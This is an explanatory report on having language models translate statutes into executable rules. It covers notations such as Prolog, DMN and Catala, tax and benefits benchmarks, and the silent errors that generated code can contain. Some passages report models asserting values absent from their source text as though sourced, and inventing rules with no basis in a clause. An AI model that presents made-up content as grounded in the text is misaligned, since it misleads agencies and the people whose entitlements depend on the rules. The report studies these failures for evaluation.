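# Using language models to turn legal text into executable rules: errors, stability across runs and human-checked reference models

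## From legal text to rules a computer can run

Executable rules are legal rules written so that a computer can work out the legal result from the facts of a case. For example, a benefits office enters a family's income and the children's ages and gets the benefit amount. A farmer answers a few questions about a planned wind turbine and learns whether to notify the authorities before building it. Writing law this way is called *rules as code*. A *formalization* is a translation of a provision into such rules, or the act of translating it. Programmers have written formalizations by hand since at least the 1980s, and researchers and governments now also use large language models to produce them.

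Only some law is suited to being turned into executable rules. In *Catala*, Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) use the term computational law for areas where the categories are well defined and officials generally aren't expected to exercise judgement, such as tax, family benefits, pension computations and monetary penalties. Agencies already run much of this law on computers, so their main concern is whether the code follows the text. Sometimes it hasn't, and people have received the wrong amounts. The French military payroll combines 174 bonuses and supplements, and the state had to scrap the system after three attempts to modernize it. Some military spouses had received a paycheck of 3 cents, and others learned years later that they owed the state enormous sums. In the United States, a faulty implementation at the Internal Revenue Service gave nearly one million people the wrong pandemic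 relief payment, or none.

Old code is also hard to inspect. Merigoux and colleagues describe the system behind the French income tax, which dates from 1990 and has 80,000 lines in an in-house language and another 6,000 in C. Only the few experts who maintain it can audit it. If the rules stay close to the statute and anyone may read them, a lawyer can at least compare the two. For permits, the benefit is that people can look up their own obligations, as they do on the Omgevingsloket, the Dutch government's permit portal. In *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, Graus (2026) compared 95 of the portal's rule sets with machine-generated ones.

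### One rule written three ways

One of the portal's rules is small enough to carry around. In ordinary language it goes like this:

> Anyone planning a wind turbine must notify the authorities before construction if the turbine generates electricity and has a rotor more than 2 metres across, unless it belongs to a wind farm of three or more turbines or stands in the North Sea.

Where the duty to notify does not arise, only general rules apply. To write the rule as a formula, let E stand for "generates electricity", R for "rotor over 2 metres", F for "in a wind farm of three or more", S for "in the North Sea" and N for the duty to notify:

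N ↔ E ∧ R ∧ ¬F ∧ ¬S

The sign ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and the double arrow means "if and only if". Four yes/no questions allow 2⁴ = 16 combinations of answers, and the duty arises in exactly one of them.

The same rule can be written as a *decision table*, which matches combinations of inputs to results. Silver explains in *DMN* that, by convention, each row is a rule, the last column holds the output, and a hyphen means that the input makes no difference in that row.

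| Generates electricity? | Rotor over 2 m? | Farm of three or more? | In the North Sea? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | - | - | - | general rules only |
| yes | no | - | - | general rules only |
| yes | yes | yes | - | general rules only |
| yes | yes | no | yes | general rules only |
| yes | yes | no | no | duty to notify |

The five rows cover 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1 of the sixteen combinations, with no overlap. An author could also use just two rows, one for the duty and below it a row of hyphens for everything else. A turbine that triggers the duty would then match both rows, so the author would have to tell the computer to take the first match. This instruction is called the table's *hit policy*, and the wrong one can make the table give incorrect results even when every row is right.

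The rule's *interface* consists of its inputs (the four questions) and its possible outputs (the two results), but not the logic that connects them. Larger rule sets chain several tables. A network of inputs, intermediate decisions and one final result is called a *decision model*.

### Prolog, DMN and Catala

Prolog is a general programming language from the logic tradition. The programmer writes statements of the form "A if B and C", and the system works backwards from A, looking for a way to establish B and C. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, used it for a controversial statute of 1981 that had created several new classes of citizenship. Their program asks the user for the facts it needs, one after another, and on request displays why it needs a fact and how it reached a conclusion. In the readable notation they favoured, the turbine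 rule would look like this:

```
x must notify
  if x generates electricity
  and the rotor of x exceeds 2 m
  and not [x is in a wind farm of three or more]
  and not [x is in the North Sea]
```

Here, "not" holds when the system has tried and failed to show that the condition in brackets is true, which logicians call *negation as failure*. If the program has no information about a wind farm, it treats the turbine as standing outside one, and the duty applies. Sergot and colleagues defend this for exceptions, arguing that it is natural to assume an exception doesn't apply if nobody can show that it does. They add that the assumption is safe only when the coder knows every way the condition in brackets could be true.

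The Dutch portal uses Decision Model and Notation (DMN), the industry standard for decision tables, whose first version dates from 2015. According to the standards body's summary, OMG's *Decision Model and Notation* (2024), DMN combines a diagram showing how decisions depend on each other with an expression language precise enough to execute. The diagram is meant for business analysts and managers as well as developers.

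Catala is the only one of the three languages built for law. Merigoux and colleagues designed its wording with lawyers, and the coder places each paragraph of the statute directly above the code for it. The Catala project's handbook describes lawyers and programmers working in pairs on programs that compile to ordinary languages such as Python or C. It also recommends caution before automating anything other than tax or social benefits.

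Catala's distinguishing feature is its handling of exceptions. The coder states a general case and then attaches exceptions to it, following the usual order of a statute. For the turbine, the general case would be the duty for any electricity-generating turbine with a large enough rotor, with one exception for wind farms and another for the North Sea. An offshore farm of fifty turbines falls under both exceptions. In the 2021 design, two exceptions that apply together stop the program with a conflict error unless the coder has ranked or merged them. The error is inconvenient but useful, because it alerts the coder to the overlap.

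### What makes legal text hard to translate

Statutes state the general rule first and the exceptions later, whereas programmers usually list the special cases first and leave a catch-all for the end. Merigoux and colleagues work through section 121 of the US tax code, which lets people who sell their home exclude the profit from their income if they owned and lived in it for two of the previous five years. The next subsection caps the exclusion at $250,000. A later paragraph in effect edits that subsection, replacing the figure with $500,000 for certain married couples. Another paragraph denies the exclusion to anyone who used it on a different sale within two years. A coder who stops reading early gets a program that runs without errors but grants the exclusion to people who aren't entitled to it.

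The Dutch turbine rule grew in a similar way. On 30 June 2021, the highest administrative court ruled that the general rules on turbines could not apply to wind farms, because the government had never carried out an environmental assessment of those rules. An amendment in the Dutch official gazette, Staatsblad's *Besluit van 3 mei 2022 tot wijziging van het Activiteitenbesluit milieubeheer* (2022), added the wind-farm exclusion to article 22.75, in the section on turbine noise. Anyone who had coded the turbine rule before the ruling would have had to add a question.

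The definition of a term may also be in another document. One of the decrees that the government amended in 2022 defines a "wind turbine park" as consisting of at least three turbines. In the newer rules, the drafters instead wrote "with 3 or more wind turbines" into the provisions themselves. The rotor and North Sea conditions also appear in a separate national decree. In a draft consolidated version, *Tekst Besluit activiteiten leefomgeving, zoals gewijzigd door de zienswijzeversie ontwerpbesluit windturbines leefomgeving*, article 3.11 covers turbines with a rotor over 2 metres but excludes any turbine in a North Sea wind farm "as referred to in" another section.

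Definitions found late can force changes to rules already written. Sergot and colleagues had written rules about a child's "parent" before they reached section 50 of the British act, under which a man is the father only of his legitimate children. That required a small change. But under section 47 a child can become legitimate when the parents later marry, so whether someone was a child's parent depended on the date, and the team had to revise every rule that mentioned parents.

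Dates also cause problems. The British act has a condition about the right to live in the country under the Immigration Act 1971 "as then in force", so the coder needs an old version of a different statute. Under section 121, a widow or widower may get the higher cap if the couple met the conditions immediately before the death, so the program must apply one paragraph as of an earlier day. One part of the Dutch amendment took effect on 1 July 2022. The others, including the change to article 22.75, took effect on dates left to a later royal decree, so the coder cannot tell from the amendment's text alone whether the wind-farm question applies on a given day.

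Vague terms are a different problem, because more careful reading does not make them precise. Applicants for British citizenship may have to be of "good character" or have "sufficient knowledge of English", and the act defines neither. Sergot and colleagues let the program give a qualified answer, such as "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character". Ma and Wilson (2021), in *The Legislative Recipe*, point out that drafters often choose words like "reasonable" on purpose, while muddled sentence structure is usually an accident. Better notation helps with muddled structure, but when a word is deliberately vague, the formal rules should leave its application for a person to decide.

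### Choosing one reading

A program has to return a result for every case, so the coder must settle ambiguities that a statute can leave open for decades if no dispute depends on them. Section 121 requires "2 years" of ownership and use, but Catala has no built-in definition of a year, so the coder must supply a number of days. A tax regulation sets the year at 365 days, which makes the threshold 730. Two calendar years that include a leap day have 731 days, so a seller with exactly 730 meets the regulation's threshold but falls one day short of two calendar years. The coder must also decide whether the periods of owning the house and living in it have to coincide. Merigoux and colleagues coded a reading in which they do not, so someone who rented a house for two years, then bought it, moved out and sold it two years later could still qualify.

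Coding small connecting words also involves choices that are easy to miss. Ma and Wilson describe the work of Layman Allen, an American legal scholar who began applying symbolic logic to statutes in the 1950s and examined the meaning of "unless". In the sentence "the owner must notify unless the turbine is in the North Sea", the narrow reading requires notification for turbines elsewhere but leaves open whether it is required for those in the North Sea. The wide reading also exempts turbines in the North Sea. Allen counted eight possible interpretations of one section of a sales statute. Courts tend to adopt just one of them, relying partly on other sections, which a coder working from that section alone would not have.

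The turbine rule contains at least two such choices. The first concerns old wind farms. Article 22.75, as amended, excludes wind farms with three or more turbines, but the explanatory note to the same article in Staatsblad has "*new* wind farms" with three or more. The article therefore excludes an old farm of five turbines, while the note might not. The portal's model has no question about a farm's age, so it follows the article. Most lawyers would probably agree that the article outranks the note, but somebody still had to make that decision. The second choice concerns the sea. Graus gives the model's question as whether the turbine is in the North Sea, while article 3.11 excludes only turbines in a North Sea wind *farm*. Unless the portal's full question is narrower than his summary, a single turbine at sea gets different answers under the two wordings.

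Sometimes a natural-looking translation reverses the law. Under the British act, a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". If a Prolog programmer uses negation as failure throughout, the program treats anything it cannot prove as false. When nobody knows who the parents are, it cannot prove that either one qualifies. It therefore concludes that the child has no qualifying parent, takes the contrary as shown and refuses citizenship to the infants the clause was written for. Sergot and colleagues noticed this problem and had the program ask the user about the parents instead.

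They also reported that real ambiguities were rarer than they had expected and that the intended meaning was usually easy to identify. This is some evidence, but they had no expert legal help to confirm that the readings they found easy were correct. The Catala handbook recommends instead that lawyers decide what the program does and programmers make sure the code is clean.

### Slow work, and how to judge a faster way

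In the British project, one student, Fariba Sadri, translated about 50 of the act's 73 pages into roughly 500 rules in two months. But the team never meant the system for official use and tested it only lightly. As the number of rules grew, whether a change was easy or forced a major restructuring became, in their words, "largely a matter of luck". A system that decides real cases needs more care. Merigoux and colleagues recommend that a legal expert and a programmer work together at the same desk. They call the work labour-intensive because so much of it consists of finding unstated assumptions. Graus notes that knowing which features of a turbine matter legally and knowing how to build a working decision model are separate skills, and few people have both.

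People tried to automate this translation long before today's language models. According to Graus, the earlier methods needed a custom design for each task and usually many hand-labelled examples, and tax law could be too complex for the parsers of the time. A large language model needs neither the custom design nor the labelled examples. It takes the statute as ordinary text, along with instructions, and writes rules in whatever format the user requests. This is why interest has returned and why researchers now need ways to evaluate the rules.

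Generated rules are usually compared with a *reference model*, a formalization that human experts have made or checked. Many papers call it a gold standard. *Structural similarity* measures how closely a generated decision model matches the layout of the reference, meaning the number of inputs and decisions and the connections between them. This measure can mislead, because changing ¬F to F in the turbine formula leaves the layout unchanged but moves the duty from turbines outside large wind farms to turbines inside them.

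*Outcome equivalence* is the share of test cases on which the generated model and the reference model give the same result, regardless of layout. For the turbine rule, a tester can try all sixteen combinations. A version that omits the wind-farm exclusion gets one wrong and scores 15 out of 16, or 94 per cent. A program that always answers "general rules only", even when someone must notify, gets the same score. The percentage depends on which cases the tester includes and how much each one counts.

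Both measures apply to a single generated model, but a language model can produce a different one each time. A *run* is one complete generation from one prompt. *Stability* is the degree to which repeated runs on the same legal text produce rules that decide cases alike. Differences in input names or table order do not reduce stability. But if one run includes the North Sea exclusion and another omits it, whether the owner of an offshore turbine has a duty to notify depends on which run the agency keeps.

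## What the language model is asked to produce

An agency can ask a language model to decide a case, to write a program that decides one case, or to write a program that decides all of them. Suppose an owner wants to know whether a new wind turbine requires a notification. With *direct answering*, the model reads the regulation and the owner's description and returns the result. With *per-case rules*, the model reads the same two texts and writes a program containing the rules and the owner's facts. A solver, software that works out what follows from a set of logical statements, then runs the program. With *fixed rules*, the model translates the regulation into a program once, in advance, and the agency uses that program to decide every owner's case without the model.

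### Where the variation ends up

When a language model answers each case directly, every case is exposed to the model's variability. In *TaxCalcBench*, Bock, Molisee and colleagues (2025) gave four models the complete data for 51 fairly simple US tax returns and repeated each test four times. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 32 per cent of the returns entirely right. When the researchers counted only returns that a model got right on every attempt, scores fell with each attempt they added. Some errors were small. For example, one model applied percentage brackets where the tax office requires a printed table, and got $2,789 instead of $2,792. The models date from mid-2025, and the researchers work for Column Tax, which has its own tax software and so had an interest in the comparison.

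Per-case rules are an improvement because they leave a program that an official can read, and the solver does the arithmetic. But the model writes a new program for each person, so two owners with identical turbines can still fall under different versions of the law. An official who wanted to be sure of the outcomes would have to read every program.

Differences between runs are confined to the drafting stage only if the model writes fixed rules. The model may produce five different versions on five runs, but the agency picks one, and the same facts then give the same result until somebody edits the rules. Commercial tax software already works this way, except that people wrote its rules by hand. According to Bock and colleagues, companies have built only about a dozen such programs for US income tax.

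The drawback is that an error in fixed rules repeats in every case it affects. Suppose that one in twenty generated versions of the turbine rule leaves out the wind-farm exclusion, and that 1,000 owners of turbines in large farms ask about their duties. With per-case rules, about 50 of them are wrongly told that they must notify. With fixed rules, there is a 95 per cent chance that none are and a 5 per cent chance that all 1,000 are. The expected number of wrong answers is 50 either way, but with fixed rules the agency can check one program before anyone relies on it, and can correct it for everyone if a complaint reveals a mistake. If nobody checks the program, the agency has replaced many scattered errors with a small risk of giving every affected owner the wrong answer.

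Fixed rules also need facts in the right form. On the Dutch permit portal, people answer the questions themselves. If a language model instead fills in the answers from an applicant's letter, it reintroduces variation in the facts, even though the rules never change.

### The evidence from tax cases

Much of the evidence on direct answering and per-case rules comes from the StAtutory Reasoning Assessment (SARA), a 2020 dataset of nine sections of the US tax code and 376 invented cases. In 276 of the cases the question is whether a provision applies, and in the other 100 it is how much tax somebody owes. SARA's makers translated all the sections and cases into Prolog by hand, and the Prolog version solves every case. They had edited the sections to remove ambiguity, so SARA can't measure how well a model handles vague law.

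*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Financial Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) compared three methods on the 100 calculation cases. In direct answering, the model received the statutes and the case and calculated the tax. In the per-case rules method, it wrote a Prolog program from the same texts, and the case counted as unanswered if the program failed to run or took more than ten seconds. In the third method, the statutes had already been written in Prolog by hand, and the model translated only the facts of the case, with five translated cases as examples. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the true amount to the dollar.

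| Model | Direct answering | Per-case rules | Expert-written fixed rules, facts from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48 right, 52 wrong | 39 right, 31 wrong, 30 unanswered | 87 right, 8 wrong, 5 unanswered |
| o3 | 56 right, 44 wrong | 75 right, 15 wrong, 10 unanswered | 81 right, 13 wrong, 6 unanswered |
| GPT-5 | 76 right, 24 wrong | 53 right, 13 wrong, 34 unanswered | 86 right, 9 wrong, 5 unanswered |
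| DeepSeek-V3 | 22 right, 78 wrong | 11 right, 43 wrong, 46 unanswered | 78 right, 18 wrong, 4 unanswered |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74 right, 26 wrong | 38 right, 10 wrong, 52 unanswered | 40 right, 16 wrong, 44 unanswered |

Writing a program for each case cut the number of wrong answers for all five models, but only o3 also got more cases right. For the other four, the main change was that they left more cases unanswered. GPT-5 did better with a simpler method, in which the researchers asked it for a direct answer twice and accepted only matching amounts. It got 73 cases right and 9 wrong, and left 18 unanswered.

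Whether no answer is better than a wrong one depends on what each costs. Jurayj and colleagues set the cost of an unanswered case at $270, the average amount an American spends on filing taxes. For wrong answers, they counted the full amount of any overstatement of tax and 20 per cent of any large understatement. By this measure, the cost for o3 was about $6,400 per case when it answered directly and $47 when it wrote programs.

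The expert-written rules made the biggest difference for most models. GPT-4.1 went from 39 correct answers to 87, but some of that gain came from five worked examples that another model had picked for their similarity to the case. With five random examples instead, it got 71 right, still far above 39. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out long intermediate steps before answering, hardly improved. The researchers suspect that those steps interfere with the simple task of copying facts into a set format. Because the expert rules were correct, these scores are the best that could be expected if a language model wrote the fixed rules instead.

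Newer models do much better at direct answering, at least by a looser standard. In *Solving versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) tested six models on 91 SARA cases and accepted any answer within 10 per cent of the true amount. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini scored 96.7 per cent and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus 93.4 per cent. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 29.7 and 17.9 per cent, but both answered without step-by-step reasoning, which probably explains much of the gap. With a tolerance of 1 per cent, GPT-5 mini scored 87.9 per cent. This stricter figure is more relevant in practice, because a tax office would not accept a return that is 9 per cent off.

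In the same experiment, the researchers inserted contradictions into the cases, such as one sentence saying that Alice and Bob file jointly and another saying that they file separately. The models could return no answer, but the four most accurate ones usually ignored the conflict, giving the same answer as before in 63 to 76 per cent of these cases. Ordinary accuracy scores miss this weakness. When the researchers asked these models to check the facts instead of calculating the tax, they flagged 75 to 83 per cent of the contradictions. A form that feeds fixed rules can prevent this particular problem because a single field for filing status can't hold two values, though somebody still has to enter the right one.

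SARA has been public for years, so some models may have been trained on its cases. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, tested for this by asking models to pick out SARA's exact wording from close paraphrases. They concluded that familiarity with the dataset had partly inflated the scores. When they changed amounts in the statutes and cases, direct answering was less robust than a pipeline in which the model translated the facts and a solver applied human-coded rules. This comparison favours the solver, because the researchers updated its rules and used the same rules to calculate the correct answers. An agency would have to update the rules itself whenever the law changed.

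*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, with 6,232 tasks on federal taxes, airline baggage fees, state housing law and immigration appeals. Each area has a hard subset, and the one for SARA's calculations has 35 cases. The best score on those 35 was 44.4 per cent, by o3 writing Prolog without worked examples. GPT-5.1 scored 44.0 per cent that way and 15.9 per cent when it answered directly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better with direct answers (41.2 per cent) than with Prolog (21.9 per cent). The margins of error are around 15 points, so these scores don't reliably rank the best models. The 44.4 per cent is also not comparable with the 75 cases that o3 got right for Jurayj and colleagues, who included all the easy cases.

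The results don't show whether per-case rules work better than direct answers in general. Worked examples raised o3's score on baggage fees from 18.5 to 90.8 per cent but lowered it on the tax cases from 44.4 to 15.2 per cent. Across all areas, a large share of the failures were wrong answers, many of them from Prolog programs that ran normally.

Dou and colleagues considered translating each statute once into a reusable library, but instead had a model write the rules afresh for each task's reference program, partly because a faulty program then affects only one task. This makes sense for a benchmark, but an agency that did the same would have to check thousands of programs instead of one.

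### Getting the right text in front of the model

An agency that wants fixed rules must first collect the law. A team at Georgetown University found this harder than expected for two US programmes: the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which provides food aid, and Medicaid, which covers health care for people with low incomes. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* describes the team's experiments from June 2024 to February 2025. The main model was GPT-4o, so the scores are now out of date, but the condition of the documents is a problem for any model.

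Alaska's SNAP manual has 350 pages and California's has 1,395. Georgia's came as separate PDF files that the team had to merge. Some of California's Medicaid pages were scans on which officials had crossed out revoked policy with a pen. The Texas Medicaid guide left out the sections on income and assets and linked to them on another page, so a model given only the main document would not have those rules.

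Manuals of this size were too long for the model to process at once, so the team used *retrieval*. Software cut the documents into chunks and stored each as a list of numbers representing its meaning. GPT-4o wrote search queries, the software fetched the chunks closest in meaning, and the team added them to the prompt. The team had to balance the number of chunks, because too few could leave out a relevant passage and the model tended to overlook it among too many. The provisions behind a single rule were sometimes scattered across a manual, so the team added a step that re-ranked the search results.

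The model's answers could be incomplete even when it had the manual. In one experiment, the team asked GPT-4o 19 questions about each state's programme, and two reviewers, who were not policy experts, scored the replies from 1 to 5. For SNAP, every state averaged above 4 for accuracy, but the averages for completeness ranged from 1.7 to 3.2. When asked who qualifies for SNAP in Georgia, the model listed people aged 53 to 59 who were fit for employment and had enrolled in a work programme. These look like the criteria for the work programme, and software built on them would deny food aid to most people entitled to it.

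The model did better when the team told it what to look for. They wrote a *template*, a list of named entries such as the income limit for each family size, and asked GPT-4o to fill in the values for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. Without the policy documents, it got none of the income and asset limits right. It did well on citizenship and work requirements, which vary less between states, with one error on residency in Texas. With retrieval from the documents, it filled in all but one category correctly for each state: it got Georgia's certification period, Pennsylvania's deductions and Texas's monthly allotment wrong.

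The Georgia error happened because the relevant passage was missing from the database. GPT-4o supplied a value anyway, as if the answer had been in the text it received. An agency can guard against this by requiring a citation for every entry and checking that the cited passage contains the value.

A template is useful partly because it gives the model an interface to work with, but a completed template is mostly a list of values. It may contain the income limit for a family of three, but somebody still has to write the logic that decides whose income counts and which households are exempt.

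### Writing the logic in one step or several

For the logic, the Georgetown team gave GPT-4o the small task of writing a Python program that determines whether a SNAP applicant in Georgia has to register for work. They provided a policy excerpt that they had checked for completeness, and compared three ways of prompting the model.

A short prompt produced a program that crashed because it relied on the applicant's school status without asking for it. A detailed prompt, which told the model to list the inputs, define how they relate and handle missing answers, produced the best program of the three. That program was still only partly correct, and its thresholds were written into the code, where an official would struggle to update them.

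Errors compounded when the model worked in stages, first summarizing the policy, then writing *pseudocode* (program steps in ordinary language), then Python. The team had expected this approach to give the best results. The summary included the requirement that people aged 51 to 59 register but left out exemptions, such as the one for people caring for a child under six. The pseudocode exempted every caretaker without checking whom they cared for. It also used "head of household" without defining it as an input, which made the final program crash. The team blamed the loss of detail between stages. The ranking of the three prompts is tentative because the team tested one model on one small task and, as Digital Government Hub notes, had no expert-written test cases.

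A study of Australian consumer law points in the same direction, however. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, translated provisions on complaint handling from a telecommunications code. *Deontic* logic deals with obligations, permissions and prohibitions, and *defeasible* means that one rule can give way to another. In their notation, a supplier's duty to keep a complaint open and its permission to close one look like this:

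```
complaint(X) => [O] -closeComplaint(X)
complaint(X), consentConsumer(X) => [P] closeComplaint(X)
```

The first line forbids closing a complaint, and the second permits closing it if the consumer consents. The logic also needs a ranking that lets the permission override the general prohibition. The researchers did not have the models produce rankings, since few came up in their material, so the pipeline only partly encodes exceptions.

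The researchers first had a model split the provisions into 22 short snippets. They then used a second prompt, with step-by-step instructions and three worked examples, to turn each snippet into rules. In a separate test, they divided the second step into choosing the terms, such as *consentConsumer*, and writing rules with them, so that different models could do each part. GPT-4o fully matched 32 of the experts' 52 rules when it worked in one step and 29 when it received its terms from DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 matched 31 in one step and 27 when it did both parts separately. Changing the model that wrote the rules made little difference in the two-stage version, so the researchers attributed the drop to the choice of terms.

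Splitting the text also made the terms inconsistent. One snippet might yield *resolveIn15Days* and another *resolvedBy15Days*, where the experts used *resolvable15Days* throughout. These mean roughly the same thing, but a computer treats them as unrelated, so a fact recorded under one name won't trigger a rule that uses another. Giving the models a list of earlier terms made them reuse terms where they didn't belong. Giving them all the snippets at once improved consistency somewhat, but the rules became less detailed, and DeepSeek-R1 produced 31 rules instead of 47. Horner and colleagues suggest merging similar terms in a separate step. They also noticed that output varied between attempts even with the model's randomness setting at zero.

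### Forms designed by people

Intermediate forms worked better when people had designed them in advance. In *Legal Requirements Translation from Law*, Singhal and Breaux (2025) studied the laws of 13 US states on when companies must tell people about a data breach. They defined Python classes (templates for data) for sections, rules, definitions, exemptions and references. A rule, for example, has a type (obligation, permission or prohibition), a person it applies to and a list of conditions. They had GPT-4o represent each paragraph of the laws with these classes.

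For each new paragraph, GPT-4o first assigned labels such as "definition" or "penalty". Software then selected three examples with matching labels and similar wording from 150 paragraphs that one of the researchers had translated by hand. With three attempts per paragraph, the full method produced an entirely correct result for 62.1 per cent of the paragraphs, compared with 42.1 per cent without the class definitions and 38.0 per cent without this method of selecting examples.

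The model itself wrote the pseudocode in Georgia and the terms in the Australian study, so any gap in them carried over to the next step. Singhal and Breaux used the same classes for every paragraph, so no condition could be lost before the model read the law, although the model could still fill in the classes wrongly. None of the studies tested this explanation directly, and they differ in many other ways.

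The two 2025 pipelines also differ in how close they get to executable rules. The Australian rules can, in principle, draw conclusions about a particular complaint. Singhal and Breaux's program runs, but it only builds an organized record of the law. Each condition in that record is text, such as "a law enforcement agency determines that the notification will impede a criminal investigation", and the program can't evaluate whether it is true in a given case. By the definition of executable rules used here, the record is a useful halfway stage. Both teams measured how closely the output matched a human version, but not how often it would decide cases correctly.

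### Repair after a failed run

The last step is to run the program and fix it if it fails. When a reference program failed, Dou and colleagues sent the code back to the model with the solver's error message and allowed one more attempt. This works for faults like the undefined "head of household" in the Georgia program, since the error message usually points to the problem. It doesn't help when a program leaves out an exemption but still runs, because there is no error message to send back.

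Singhal and Breaux's results show that a program can run without being correct. Taking the best of three attempts for each paragraph, 99.2 per cent of the programs ran, but 62.1 per cent passed every test. On a single attempt, only 40 per cent passed every test. The tests required nearly the same wording as the human version, so some of the failures may be harmless.

The figure for three attempts is also useful only if somebody can tell which attempt is correct. The researchers could, because they had a human translation of every paragraph. Dou and colleagues likewise knew the right answer to every task, and rejected programs that ran but gave the wrong answer. An agency translating a new law has no such answers until somebody works out test cases by hand.

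## The mistakes language models make in translating law

A *loud error* in generated rules is easy to find because it prevents the code from running or crashes it partway through a case, usually with a message that points to the faulty line. A *silent error* lets the program run normally and return plausible results. To find it, somebody has to try a case in which the faulty rule and the law give different answers.

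*An Extensive Empirical Study on Code Translation Technique* (2026), which covers ordinary software, sorts errors into syntax errors, static semantic errors (such as text stored where a number belongs), runtime errors and logical errors. Only logical errors produce no error message. The study classifies a program with several errors by the most severe one, and ranks syntax errors above logical ones. Some programs in the syntax group therefore probably also have faulty logic, which nobody will notice until the syntax is fixed.

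### Errors that stop the program

Kant, Nabi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning*, asked several models to write the rules of US health insurance policies in Prolog. DeepSeek-R1 left a bracket open in one program, which made the code invalid. OpenAI's o3-mini left `_in_claim` off the end of a rule's name and so called `day_3_fsh_tests_since_age_40`, which doesn't exist.

An unclosed bracket causes an error the first time anyone runs the program. A variable that the program uses but never collects, like the school status in the Georgetown team's code for Georgia, can go unnoticed for longer. Python looks up a name only when it reaches the line that uses it, so such a program could handle hundreds of applicants before crashing on the first one whose case depends on the missing fact.

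Some mistakes trigger an error message in one formal language but not in another. Prolog stopped at o3-mini's misnamed rule, whereas the inconsistent terms that Horner and colleagues found in their Australian telecommunications rules would produce no error message.

*From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026) measured how much models improve when they receive error messages from a compiler, the tool that turns source code into a working program. Syntax errors fell by about 75 per cent and references to undefined names by 87 per cent. The tasks were general programming, but there is no obvious reason why legal code would differ.

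A repaired program can still give the wrong answer. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, had five models translate clauses from non-disclosure agreements into code for a logic solver. The solver checked whether a given statement followed from the clause, contradicted it or did neither. If the code failed, the model had up to three rounds to repair it. After that, all of Claude Sonnet 4.6's programs were usable, but 25.5 per cent of them gave the wrong answer. Some of those answers are debatable, since the study's two human annotators agreed on only 81 per cent of examples.

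### Errors that let it run

Many silent errors come from a single wrong word. A hospital policy in Kant and colleagues' study refuses a claim if the injury results from a listed activity, such as skydiving, or if the claimant is 80 or older. In some attempts, DeepSeek-R1 joined the two conditions with "and" instead of "or". Its rules still correctly refuse an 81-year-old skydiver's claim and pay a 30-year-old's claim for pneumonia. A claim from a 30-year-old who breaks a leg skydiving exposes the mistake, because the policy excludes it but the generated rules pay it.

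Code can leave out a condition even if every line in it is correct. Another policy, on fertility treatment, requires a hormone test. Women aged 39 and over need a test from the past six months. For women under 40, only the latest result must be below a limit, but from the age of 40, all earlier results must be below it too. GPT-4o included the rule that starts at 40 but left out the one that starts at 39. A 39-year-old whose latest result is below the limit but eight months old would pass this check in GPT-4o's code but fail it under the policy.

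Models can drop an exception or apply it too widely. The turbine rule without its wind-farm exclusion shows the first error, which only a case involving a turbine in a large onshore wind farm exposes. In the fertility rules, o3-mini kept an exception for women with premature ovarian failure but applied it to everyone aged 40 or over. A case involving a 42-year-old who doesn't have that condition and fails the ordinary criteria can expose this error, because the generated rules could let her qualify.

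A model can also translate the exceptions to a rule but omit the rule itself. One output for the Australian code listed four situations in which a supplier may close a complaint, but left out the general duty to keep complaints open. The generated rules therefore did not prohibit a supplier from closing a complaint in any other situation. In an early test, a model turned the permission to close a complaint with the consumer's consent into a duty to close it. A supplier that kept working on the problem after the consumer had consented would then be in breach.

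A wrong threshold may affect very few cases. If a program has "at least 2 metres" where the turbine rule has "more than 2 metres", the result changes only for a rotor that measures exactly 2 metres. A misapplied tax rate reaches much further. Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software*, found that a model asked to calculate tax with progressive brackets may apply the highest rate to the whole income. In their example, a single American pays 10 per cent on the first $11,600 and 12 per cent on income above that, up to $47,150:

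- Correct tax on $20,000: $1,160 + $1,008 = $2,168
- Tax at 12 per cent on everything: $2,400

The faulty version passes a common test for tax software, which checks that people with more income never pay less tax. Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues therefore also test how fast the tax rises, which should be 10 cents per extra dollar in the lower bracket and 12 cents in the next.

A program can also define a term too narrowly. One agreement in Wang and colleagues' data protects all information, regardless of the "way or form" in which a party discloses or records it. A program that covers only documents and recordings leaves out a trade secret told over the telephone. Most lawyers would probably call this omission an error, but Wang and colleagues, who judge examples by strict logic, hold that a reader must add an assumption to conclude that the clause covers speech.

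Models often add assumptions when translating law, and some have no basis in the text. Given a clause that only requires the parties to return materials on request, one model added rules about permissions and about duties that continue after the agreement ends. Whether a party may keep a copy could then depend on a rule the model made up.

People make many of these mistakes too. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists errors such as swapped connectives, lost negations and reversed "if–then" statements. The list draws partly on an earlier analysis of 604,000 faulty logic translations by students.

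Horner and colleagues' results suggest that silent errors may concentrate in the conditions of rules. GPT-4o fully matched 32 expert rules and got the conclusion right but not the conditions for another 10. Its conditions therefore differed from the experts' in about a quarter of the rules for which it got the conclusion right.

### The Catala benchmark

Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025) ran the largest test of translation into Catala, the language built for law, in *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs*. They used French provisions, mostly on benefits and taxes, that lawyers and programmers had already translated, with 416 for training, 86 for tuning and 89 for testing. For each provision, the model received the legal text and the declarations of the names and data types it needed, so it didn't have to design an interface.

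GPT-4.1 had probably seen almost no Catala. With no examples in the prompt, it produced valid syntax for two of the 89 provisions (2.2 per cent). The rate rose to 46.1 per cent with one example and 88.8 per cent with sixteen. Lorenzo and colleagues also trained smaller open models on the 416 provisions. The best, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, produced valid syntax for 83 of the 89 (93.3 per cent).

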